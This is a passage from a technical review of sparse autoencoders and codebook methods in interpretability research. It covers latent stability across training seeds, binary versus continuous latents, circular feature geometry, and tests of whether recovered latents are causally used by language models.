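| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 49.9 | 11.8 |

These figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, probably in part because they don't also require the encoder vectors to match. They also show a trade-off, since the most reproducible design reconstructs the activations least accurately. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

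Removing an unstable latent usually does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and, separately, four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones still harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. Unstable latents tend to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

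Together, the unstable latents cover much the same region of the activation space across runs. For example, one run might represent a plane with arrows at 0 and 90 degrees, and another might represent the same plane with arrows at 45 and 135 degrees. A concept with a circular layout, such as the days of the week, could produce this kind of difference.

A test of the explanation used artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time. A latent for one of the 20 had only about a one-in-four chance of reappearing in another run. All 100 features were real, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that there were no real features to find.

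It is less certain that this happens in language models. The unstable latents in GPT-2 cover a region with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the layer's width, which is much less specific than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other causes.

Researchers normally check stability by training several dictionaries, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they could often predict it from just one. They combined six simple statistics, such as how often and how strongly a latent is active. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent using frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a latent is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

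Crowded latents recurred more often than less crowded ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more ways to place the directions. They also checked that the matches were not just nearby directions, and found that matched latents were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90.

### Latents that dominate

A latent can recur in every run and still have several meanings or duplicate another latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore judges a dictionary by whether it forms a set of "atomic interpretable units", in which each latent stands for one concept and each concept has one latent. Zhang and Wang derive five criteria: no redundancy, completeness, one meaning per latent, no dead latents, and few active latents per input.

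They applied these to more than 600 SAEs, paying particular attention to dominant latents, which make up the largest share of total activation. To measure whether a latent has one meaning, they gave a language model a description of the latent and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activate the latent. The ranking was exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. Random guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time.

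That difference is small and was not significant for the Gated or JumpReLU designs. The difference in redundancy is clearer. In the typical SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates, judged by decoder direction, as the average active latent.

In one dictionary, for example, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". The first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Their decoder directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activations on a set of prompts, both raised the score of the same next token by similar amounts. They use the term feature sharding for latents like these, which respond in different contexts but have much the same effect. An analyst who looked only at the text that activates these latents would miss how similar their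 effects are.

Zhang and Wang define one meaning per latent relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail, so the framework doesn't determine what the atoms are. If an explanation needs only the concept "base64", separate latents for its letters and digits are redundant, but if it needs to distinguish letters from digits, a single base64 latent has too many meanings.

### Does a unit have to be unique?

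Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, accept that dictionaries often disagree but think that better training can largely fix the problem. Like Paulo and Belrose, they pair the latents of two runs one to one. They then average the similarity over all $n$ pairs:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(i,j)} \frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

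where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are decoder vectors from the two runs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80. This is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80 per cent of latents recurred. The rarest latents averaged 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96.

Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Suppose a dictionary never produces the same activation from two different sets of strengths, each with at most $k$ active latents. With enough varied data and perfect reconstruction, any two dictionaries that meet this condition must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. The condition requires every set of $2k$ decoder vectors to be linearly independent, so $2k$ can't exceed the width of the layer. Lim and colleagues tested a case at this limit, with 256 active latents in a layer 512 wide, and only 3.4 per cent of the latents were stable, compared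 with 64 per cent when 64 were active. However, most latents in the first case were also rarely active, which may have contributed to the low stability.

The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but it assumes perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs never achieve. Its guarantee also assumes more than $10^{300}$ examples for 16,384 latents with 64 active. Agreement also depends on the size of the dictionary. On artificial data with 80 true features, SAEs with 160 latents each recovered the features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreed with each other less, at 0.77. With more latents than features, each run could end up with any of several good matches for the same feature. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a language model.

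Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more practical way to get consistent latents. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

Leask and colleagues are more willing to accept having no single correct dictionary. They suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is enough for many purposes. For example, someone looking for hypotheses about news headlines can use the ones a dictionary suggests even if another dictionary would have suggested different ones, and a latent used for steering only needs to have the right effect.

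Song and colleagues reply that consistency matters more once researchers build on one another's results. If latents change from run to run, researchers have to write new descriptions for every new dictionary, and a circuit traced through one dictionary is hard to check in another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

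The problem is worst for claims that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of one day listing all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie. But if a third of the latents in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, a search for deception could miss it in one dictionary and find it in another.

### Codes built into a network

Doubts about uniqueness apply differently to codebooks than to SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same network give two descriptions of the same computation, but a codebook is part of the network, so that network has no alternative set of codes to choose from. Retraining with another seed would produce a different network, which might do the same task with different codes, so findings about the first network's codes would not necessarily apply to the second.

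Codes may also combine simpler features. Each MLP in the state-machine network could use only one code per token, so the code for state 40 may combine "tens digit 4" and "units digit 0".

Tamkin and colleagues trained state-machine networks with codebooks of 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 codes, but they changed $k$ at the same time and compared the networks only on loss and accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether codes split as codebooks grow. The researchers also don't report whether the same codes reappear when only the seed changes. In their model of children's stories, a few codes were active very often and most very rarely. If codes are like latents in this respect, many may not be reproducible.

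The state machine would be a good test because its states are known. Researchers could train the network from several seeds and check whether state 40 gets its own code each time. They could also train a meta-SAE on the code vectors to see whether the codes for states 40, 41 and 42 share a direction for the digit 4.

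## Whether features are on or off, or a matter of degree

If the codes for states 40, 41 and 42 share a direction, an analyst could treat each code as a separate feature that is either on or off, or treat the shared direction as a single feature that is present to varying degrees. Tamkin and colleagues call these views features-as-points and features-as-directions. Codebooks are based on the first view and SAEs on the second, so the case for each method depends partly on which view fits real networks.

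### The case against directions

Tamkin and colleagues object that a single direction can hold several features. Positive values could stand for one property and negative values for another. SAE latents can't be negative, but a network could also give different meanings to different ranges of positive strength. For example, a later layer could compute three scores from a strength $x$ and act on the highest.

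| Strength $x$ | Score 1: $x$ | Score 2: $2x-1$ | Score 3: $5x-7$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | score 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | score 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | score 3 |

One SAE latent could reconstruct all three cases exactly, but an analyst who looked only at the examples that activate it most strongly would miss two of the three features. A network could work this way, but Tamkin and colleagues don't give an example of a trained one that does.

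Activation strengths are also hard to interpret. A high value for an anger latent might mean that the text is very angry, or that the network assigns a high probability to the text being slightly angry. An analyst who knows that a latent's value is 0.52, or that it is higher than on 90 per cent of inputs, still has to decide whether the feature is present. Values are hard to compare between latents too, because a small value of one may affect later layers more than a large value of another.

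Their remaining objection is that weak activations can carry information that an analyst ignores. They argue that a sparsity penalty makes most latents weak without forcing them to zero. This is less of a problem for current SAEs, which set most latents to exactly zero. But the exact strength of an active latent, unlike the fixed value of a code, can still carry information that the latent's description leaves out. For example, a latent described as "French" might take the value 2.0 on French news and 2.3 on French recipes.

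### Graded properties

Tamkin and colleagues worry that codes, which are either on or off, can't express properties that come in degrees, such as sentiment. They suggest that a network could activate more codes for stronger sentiment, spread them over neighbouring tokens, or use a separate code for each level. Each of these solutions makes the codes harder to read, because an analyst has to find all the codes for sentiment and work out their order. Tamkin and colleagues also take the good accuracy of their language models as a sign that the restriction to on/off codes does little harm, but the accuracy shows only that a network can learn to work within the restriction.

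Cosine similarity ignores an activation's length, which also makes it harder to give each level its own code. If activations contained only sentiment, with (0, 1) for mild and (0, 3) for strong, both would select the same codes. Adding a constant 1 in the first coordinate gives (1, 1) and (1, 3), which point in different directions, at 45 and 72 degrees, so different codes can match them. A network could learn to add such a constant, but it would have to rearrange its activations.

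### Forcing latents to be 0 or 1

Codebook networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of making units discrete. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, came closer by leaving the network unchanged and comparing continuous latents with on-or-off ones. They were concerned about latents that respond to different kinds of text at different strengths. One latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, was active inside the documentation in Python code over the top seven tenths of its range, but on many other kinds of text at lower strengths.

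Their binary version adds one step to a TopK SAE or transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + b_{\text{dec}}$$

"Binarise" turns every positive value into 1 and everything else into 0, so the output is a constant offset plus at most $k$ fixed vectors. This step has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead.

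Most of their experiments used skip-transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to the predicted output. That path stays continuous even when the latents are binary, so graded information can still reach the output without passing through them. On SmolLM2-135M they trained versions with $k$ = 16, 32, 64 and 128, with three random seeds for each. They also trained one binary and one continuous transcoder with $k = 32$ on the larger SmolLM2-1.7B.

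Binary latents reconstructed the activations less accurately than continuous latents and raised the model's next-token loss more when put into the model. To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues sampled 400 latents from each set. The language model Llama 3.1 described each latent using examples from across its activation range, then used the description to judge whether new examples would activate it. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. When the task was to judge a highlighted token, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones in every layer and at every $k$.

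The advantage often disappeared when they weighted each latent by how often it was active. In one layer, the most frequent binary latent was active on over half of tokens, while no continuous latent was active on more than a tenth. These very frequent latents tended to have low scores, so a few of them can reverse the comparison.

| Dictionary | Latents | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
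| Binary | nine active on 1% of tokens, scoring 0.9; one active on 50%, scoring 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Continuous | ten active on 1% of tokens, scoring 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The plain average is more useful to someone searching the dictionary for a latent about a particular subject. The weighted average matters more to someone explaining what is active on a given token, because they would often encounter the frequent, unreadable latent.

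Even a high score can be misleading. Quirke and colleagues examined a binary latent that had perfect scores and was described as responding to "search" and related words. They found several uses of those words on which it was inactive. The test did not detect this because its negative examples were random passages, which rarely contain "search".

They also tested whether a classifier could detect known concepts from a few latents, a method called sparse probing. Some of the transcoders were trained further to make the model's predictions match the original's more closely.

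| Probing score (%), SmolLM2-135M | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, extra training | Binary, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| Layer 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| Layer 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| Layer 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

In Quirke and colleagues' figures, binary transcoders did better in three of the four layers both before and after the extra training, although the researchers write that they did worse before it. Discarding strengths therefore didn't generally make concepts harder to detect. Another binary version, which picks one latent from each of $k$ groups and uses a smoother gradient estimate, avoided the loss in layer 0.

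### Whether the extra meanings moved elsewhere

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but can't prove, that the information once held in weak activations moved into the very frequent latents. If so, suppressing polysemanticity in one place makes it appear in another, and no dictionary will fully break activations down into interpretable parts. They don't recommend binary latents for most purposes.

The results on the larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, don't fit this pattern well. Binary latents stayed ahead after weighting, scoring 0.80 against 0.66 on highlighted tokens and 0.70 against 0.67 on whole passages. This single run isn't conclusive, but it suggests the reversal may be specific to the smaller model.

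A latent can also be active often and hard to describe even if it doesn't have several meanings. Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Two on-or-off latents that contribute 1 and 2 can represent it exactly, and each is active half the time. The latent that contributes 1 acts as the last binary digit of the value, so it is on for 1 and 3, and a reader would see no common theme in its examples. The continuous transcoder had no very frequent latents, so for this to explain the frequent binary latents, they would have to help encode the strength of many rarer features at once. Researchers could test whether the frequent binary latents are on when the continuous latents are strong, but Quirke and colleagues did not report doing so.

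Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that SAE latents remain polysemantic because the network also encodes how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" but anxiety next to "diagnosis". When he trained an SAE together with a component that models combinations, reconstruction error fell from 0.275 to 0.162. However, when he added a similar component to an already trained SAE, 95.5 per cent of the correction came from its linear part, which computes ordinary weighted sums. His results support some role for interactions, but not as the main explanation for what SAEs miss.

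### Penalising frequent units

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tried to prevent frequently active units during training. Their autoencoder adds a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how much information the pattern of active units carries, rather than fixing the number of active units. A unit that is on for a share $p$ of the tokens in a batch adds $-p \log_2 p$ to the penalty, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 50 per cent and about 0.07 when $p$ is 1 per cent. A second penalty discourages units from varying together.

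They report that this avoids the frequently active units found in ordinary SAEs. This may be partly because they rank units by how far each is from its average value. A unit that is on half the time is never very far from its average, so it is less likely to count as significantly active. Their counts are therefore not directly comparable with those of Quirke and colleagues.

In the table, an active unit is one that stood out on enough tokens to be assessed. A unit's readability score is the share of its held-out examples that GPT-4.1 mini judged to fit its description.

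| Layer of Llama 3.2 | Active units, binary | Active units, TopK SAE | Readability, binary | Readability, TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model, layer 5 | 3,012 | 3,531 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 1B model, layer 9 | 4,675 | 3,179 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 1B model, layer 11 | 5,464 | 3,417 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 1B model, layer 14 | 6,120 | 2,702 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 3B model, layer 20 | 9,308 | 3,234 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

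The binary autoencoder usually found many more active units, but they were less readable on average. Cho and colleagues suggest that some represent complex features that are hard to put into words. They also suggest that continuous properties, such as the components of a colour, break up into several binary units. This could explain why the binary count grows in later layers while the SAE count does not, though they haven't tested it.

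Some relevant evidence comes from a version that combines several bits into one number before decoding. Two bits can represent four strengths: 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. With two bits per unit in layer 11, reconstruction error fell by 30 per cent, the number of active units fell from 5,464 to 4,195, and average readability rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.37. This is what one would expect if some binary units had represented different levels of the same property. But the two-bit encoder was also twice as large, so extra capacity may explain part of the improvement in reconstruction.

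Cho and colleagues also claim that binary units can separate features that lie at different distances along the same direction. Their encoder does not seem able to do this. A unit turns on when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates is at least zero, so doubling the activation never changes which units are on. The encoder in Quirke and colleagues' version has learned offsets, so the activation's length can affect which units turn on.

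### One code per word, found after training

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* goes further by allowing only one unit at a time. Its method assigns each word's activations in a lower layer to one of 400 codes, then uses the codes to predict the activations in a higher layer, without changing the language model. A choice among 400 codes carries at most 9 bits, which is very little information for representing a vector of several hundred numbers.

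The decoder also receives the lower layer's continuous vectors, so the codes don't have to carry all the information. Without this extra input, the codes became more alike in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and removing a code's direction from the sentence did less damage in seven of the nine. The codes generally worked better as separate concepts when the continuous vectors could carry graded detail, much as the skip connection does in Quirke and colleagues' transcoders.

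In the main test, the researchers found the word that mattered most to the model's prediction, removed the direction of its code from the vector for the whole sentence, and measured how well a classifier could still label the sentence. This lowered accuracy more than the equivalent test with a cross-layer SAE in ten of twelve combinations of model and task. In the model RoBERTa, accuracy on movie reviews fell from about 87 to 6 per cent. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50 per cent, so the intervention must have reversed most of the classifier's answers rather than simply erasing the sentiment.

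In one study, 14 participants guessed the model's prediction correctly 78 per cent of the time from a word cloud for the relevant code, compared with 54 per cent from word clouds produced by a clustering method. The study did not include SAEs.

These results show that a single code can pick out something important, but they are weaker evidence that features are points. The ablation removes any component along the code's direction, whatever its length, so it treats the code as a direction. The movie-review labels are also only positive or negative, so the test can't detect lost information about how positive a review is.

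### Features that lie on a circle

Some properties need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into simpler parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, as with separate directions for each breed of dog. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. A full circle, for example, is irreducible because its two coordinates are linked by $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ and are both non-zero at almost every point.

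An SAE needs only four latents to represent a circle, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with at most two active at once. For example, strengths of 0.87 and 0.5 on the first two exactly reconstruct a point at 30 degrees. But, as with the "blue square", the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, so training tends to produce many latents around the circle, each covering a small arc. Engels and colleagues used this to search for circles. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations using one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in order around circles. Days and months did so in Mistral 7B too.

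Codes with fixed lengths can only mark points around the circle. If one code is active at a time, representing every angle to within 5 degrees takes 36 codes, each covering a 10-degree arc.

| Largest error allowed | Codes needed |
|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 12 |
| 5 degrees | 36 |
| 1 degree | 180 |

Activating two codes at once from a single codebook doesn't represent the angle more precisely here. If the codes are evenly spaced and equal in length, the two most similar to an activation are always the ones on either side of it, and their sum points halfway between them. Thirty-six codes therefore give 36 midpoints, which are still 10 degrees apart. Two separate codebooks with six codes each could represent the angle together, since they have 36 combinations, but an analyst would have to read both codes to know the angle.

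An SAE with 36 latents that activates only one at a time has a worst error of about 9 per cent of the circle's radius, the same as for codes. The advantage of continuous strengths comes from blending neighbouring latents, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

This matters only if the network uses the points between the days. Engels and colleagues found evidence that it does, since phrases about early and late times of day moved the representation towards the previous or next day. If the week were spread evenly around the circle, 5 degrees would be about 2.3 hours, and seven codes would be far too few.

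In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week more like seven separate states than a continuous circle. They averaged the model's activations for each day, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages and moved activations along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly between days. It changed more smoothly when they intervened near the output.

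Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. Gupta and colleagues then had the model predict the hour in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect on the predicted hour, but moving it in the separate direction associated with late and early times changed it by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations for weekdays formed seven clusters, with little between them.

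So seven codes may capture what the circle of weekdays holds, even though a circle seems to favour continuous units. The same may not be true of other shapes. Gupta and colleagues cite work that found numbers arranged in a helix and colours arranged as people perceive them, but they tested neither. They also cite Feucht and others, who found that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculation. Some properties are continuous. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small transformer represented the probabilities of possible next tokens as a detailed geometric pattern, which a short list of points could only approximate.

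Even the representations of weekdays are partly a matter of degree. When Gupta and colleagues varied how uncertain a sentence was about the day, the activations mostly moved along the lines running outward from the centre through each day. The choice of day seems discrete, but the strength of its representation can vary with confidence. Seven SAE latents could capture both the day and the confidence, whereas seven fixed codes would capture only the day. Quirke and colleagues suggest a dictionary that mixes binary and continuous latents, with the number of each learned during training.

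## Whether recovered features reflect what the network computes

The circle of weekdays was easy to see in the activations, but it contributed little to the model's prediction of the hour. A latent that is easy to describe can also contribute little to what the model predicts.

Three claims about latents are easy to confuse. The first is that a latent correlates with a concept, for example that it is active mainly on French text. The second is that the dictionary preserves the network's output, so the network predicts about the same next tokens from reconstructed activations as from the originals. The third and strongest is that the network uses the latent, meaning that later layers respond to its direction and that their response affects the output in the way the latent's description suggests.

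A latent can correlate perfectly with a concept, and its dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly, even if the network doesn't use that latent. The following example is adapted from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026). Suppose a network's activation consists of two numbers, both 1 on French text and 0 on all other text, and the later layers use only the second. A dictionary with one latent for each number reconstructs every activation exactly, so replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the output unchanged. The first number's latent correlates perfectly with French, but switching it off doesn't change the output because the later layers don't use that number.

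### Patching in a reconstruction

To test whether a dictionary preserves the network's output, researchers usually run the network twice on the same text. On the second run, they replace one layer's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and leave the later layers unchanged. The rise in next-token loss shows how much the SAE has lost that matters for prediction. This is more informative than squared error because a small error can raise the loss a lot if later layers are sensitive to its direction, while a large error has no effect if they don't use it.

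A small rise in loss doesn't show that the network uses the latents, because later layers receive only their sum. In the French example, the activation (1, 1) could be the sum of two latents, (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a single latent along the diagonal. Both dictionaries produce the same vector and therefore the same loss, but only the first contains a latent that the network doesn't use. Sparsity favours the single latent here, but as the "blue square" example showed, it can also favour a combination that the network handles as separate parts.

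A large rise also doesn't rule out that the network uses the dictionary's latents. A dictionary whose only latent is one the network relies on would reconstruct activations very poorly.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turn the patching test into a certificate. They use an SAE to calculate an upper limit on the original network's loss on new text. The SAE passes if that limit is below the loss from giving every token the same probability. Leaving out the allowances for sampling error, the limit is

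$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

where $R(M)$ is the original network's loss and $R(h)$ is the patched network's loss when it can use only latents that appeared in an earlier sample. The average difference in loss between the original and the patched network is $\epsilon$, the share of new texts that need a latent outside the sample is $\eta$, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss.

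For Llama 3 8B, the original loss was 5.29 bits per token, and uniform guessing would give 16.97. At layer 16, the three terms (10.72, 5.45 and 0.88) add up to 17.05 bits, which is more than uniform guessing would give, so the SAE fails no matter how much text the researchers test.

| Layer | Patched loss (bits) | Top token unchanged (%) | Lowest possible limit (bits) | Can pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
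| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8 | 26.29 | no |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1 | 17.05 | no |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2 | 12.52 | yes |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6 | 10.72 | yes |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0 | 7.17 | yes |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tracked the errors from layer to layer. Reconstructions of early layers were less accurate, and later layers amplified the errors. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer mattered much less.

The test is lenient in that the layer 20 SAE can pass even though the patched network's most likely token matches the original network's only about a third of the time. It is strict in another respect, because it adds the difference in loss to a patched loss that already includes it. The failures may also partly reflect how the researchers used the SAEs, since they kept only the largest latents on each token even when an SAE had been trained with a different rule.

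The certificate concerns only prediction, not the meaning or causal role of any latent. It is useful as a warning. If patching in an SAE at layer 4 severely degrades the output, a list of the latents active there is probably a poor summary of what the layer passes on.

In a related test, they kept each active latent's strength but replaced its direction with another latent's, using the same random reassignment throughout. The loss gap rose substantially in all three models, so reconstruction depends on which latents are active, not just on their number and strength. But as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out, a dictionary of meaningless latents could produce the same result.

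### Random networks and random dictionaries

If readable latents reflect what a network has learned, they should be much rarer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Across a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights, these SAEs often had automated interpretability scores and reconstruction errors similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

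The latents in the random networks correlated with things in the text. Text has plenty of structure before a network processes it, and even a random network gives each token its own vector, so an SAE may be able to find latents for particular words. The result weakens the inference from "this latent is readable" to "the network learned this feature".

Similar scores don't mean that dictionaries from trained and random networks contain similar latents. One might have mostly latents for single words, and the other more abstract ones, like the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract the latents are and routinely comparing them with latents from random networks.

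Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the network trained and made part of the SAE random. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns when it should be active.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights decide what each latent responds to, while the activation threshold and the decoder directions can learn.
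- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. "Concept detection" below is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, on tasks such as identifying someone's profession. Guessing would score 0.5.

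| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Soft-frozen latents were also almost as readable as fully trained ones, scoring 88 per cent compared with 90 per cent on an automated test of their descriptions. When measured by the rise in loss after patching, soft-frozen SAEs matched and sometimes beat fully trained ReLU SAEs, an older design.

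The fact-editing test comes closest to testing whether the network uses the features. In one example, the researchers copy some latent strengths from "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still have its people speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a poor result. In layer 19, even the fully trained SAE scored 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish between methods there.

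Only the soft-frozen SAE matches the fully trained one at editing, but its latents can still move considerably during training. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of aligning fully with any given feature, but a partial match may be enough for the test. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68, still fairly close to the original score.

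The paper's claim that its baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. The headline comparison uses whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline performs comparably to the SAEs on all of them. Over three random seeds, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong. When all features were equally common,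 TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the others almost none.

This artificial problem may be harder than the real one, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs had one active latent for every 14. But its features occur independently, unlike real features, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make recovery harder.

The experiments by Korznikov and colleagues weaken reconstruction, readability and single-latent detection as evidence that a network uses particular latents. A latent that detects professions still does so regardless of where its direction came from. They present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. The results also don't rule out evidence from interventions on named latents, such as the swap of Texas for California. Repeating those interventions with soft-frozen dictionaries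 would show whether they depend on well-learned directions. The editing test can't settle this because the latents to copy are selected by training. With tens of thousands to choose from, training may find a useful combination even if few of the latents are meaningful on their own.

### Deleting the latent for one word

It is at least clear what a latent that responds to a single word should represent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such latents by deleting them one at a time. (This is not the Cho team that built the binary autoencoder.) They looked for latents whose decoder direction pointed much more towards one word's embedding than towards any other's. Wherever a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the model's score for that word as the next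 token.

Deleting these latents lowered the word's score significantly more than deleting other latents of similar strength in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE. This is good evidence that the latents have some causal effect, but the effects were often small. For latents representing content nouns, the average fall was 0.063, which would lower the word's odds by about 6 per cent if the other scores stayed the same. For numbers, the fall was 0.52, which would lower the odds by about 40 per cent.

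Some of the effect may come from how the researchers chose the latents. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same vectors to represent words at the input and to score them at the output. Subtracting a direction close to a word's embedding can therefore lower that word's score directly, even if no layer in between uses the latent. To check for this, Cho and colleagues compared the latents with others that were equally aligned with word embeddings. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases.

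The measured outcome is also narrow. A latent for "cat" is active when the model has just read "cat", and the model seldom has to predict the same word next. A better test of whether the model uses the latent would be to delete it and see if the model can still answer a later question about the cat.

The word was often easy to recover after the deletion. Cho and colleagues read off a provisional prediction from the same layer and checked whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its earlier value. It did for 96 to 98 per cent of latents in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62 to 71 per cent in GemmaScope, a similar collection, on two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained, but the language models also differ. On the same Gemma models, they found that latents from two SAE families differed in how much their deletion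 disrupted later layers, though the effect was moderate.

A model may still use a latent that isn't necessary. In the state-machine network, several MLPs held the current state, and changing one had little effect. Latents could plausibly be redundant in the same way. Deleting all the latents for a word at once, and comparing the result with deleting equally large groups of unrelated latents, would show whether the word survives the loss of one latent because others also carry it or because the model never relied on any of them.

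### Finding a latent and changing it

Researchers usually find latents for a task by looking for the ones that are most active when the model does it. Guo and colleagues asked whether the scores used in this search predict the effect of changing a latent.

Correlations and other scores computed only from natural activations and outputs generally can't show which features a network uses. In the French example, the output depends on the second number, but the data would look exactly the same if it depended on the first. Any such score would therefore be the same in both cases, even though changing the first number would affect the output in only one. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for interventions that move activations in directions where natural text doesn't vary.

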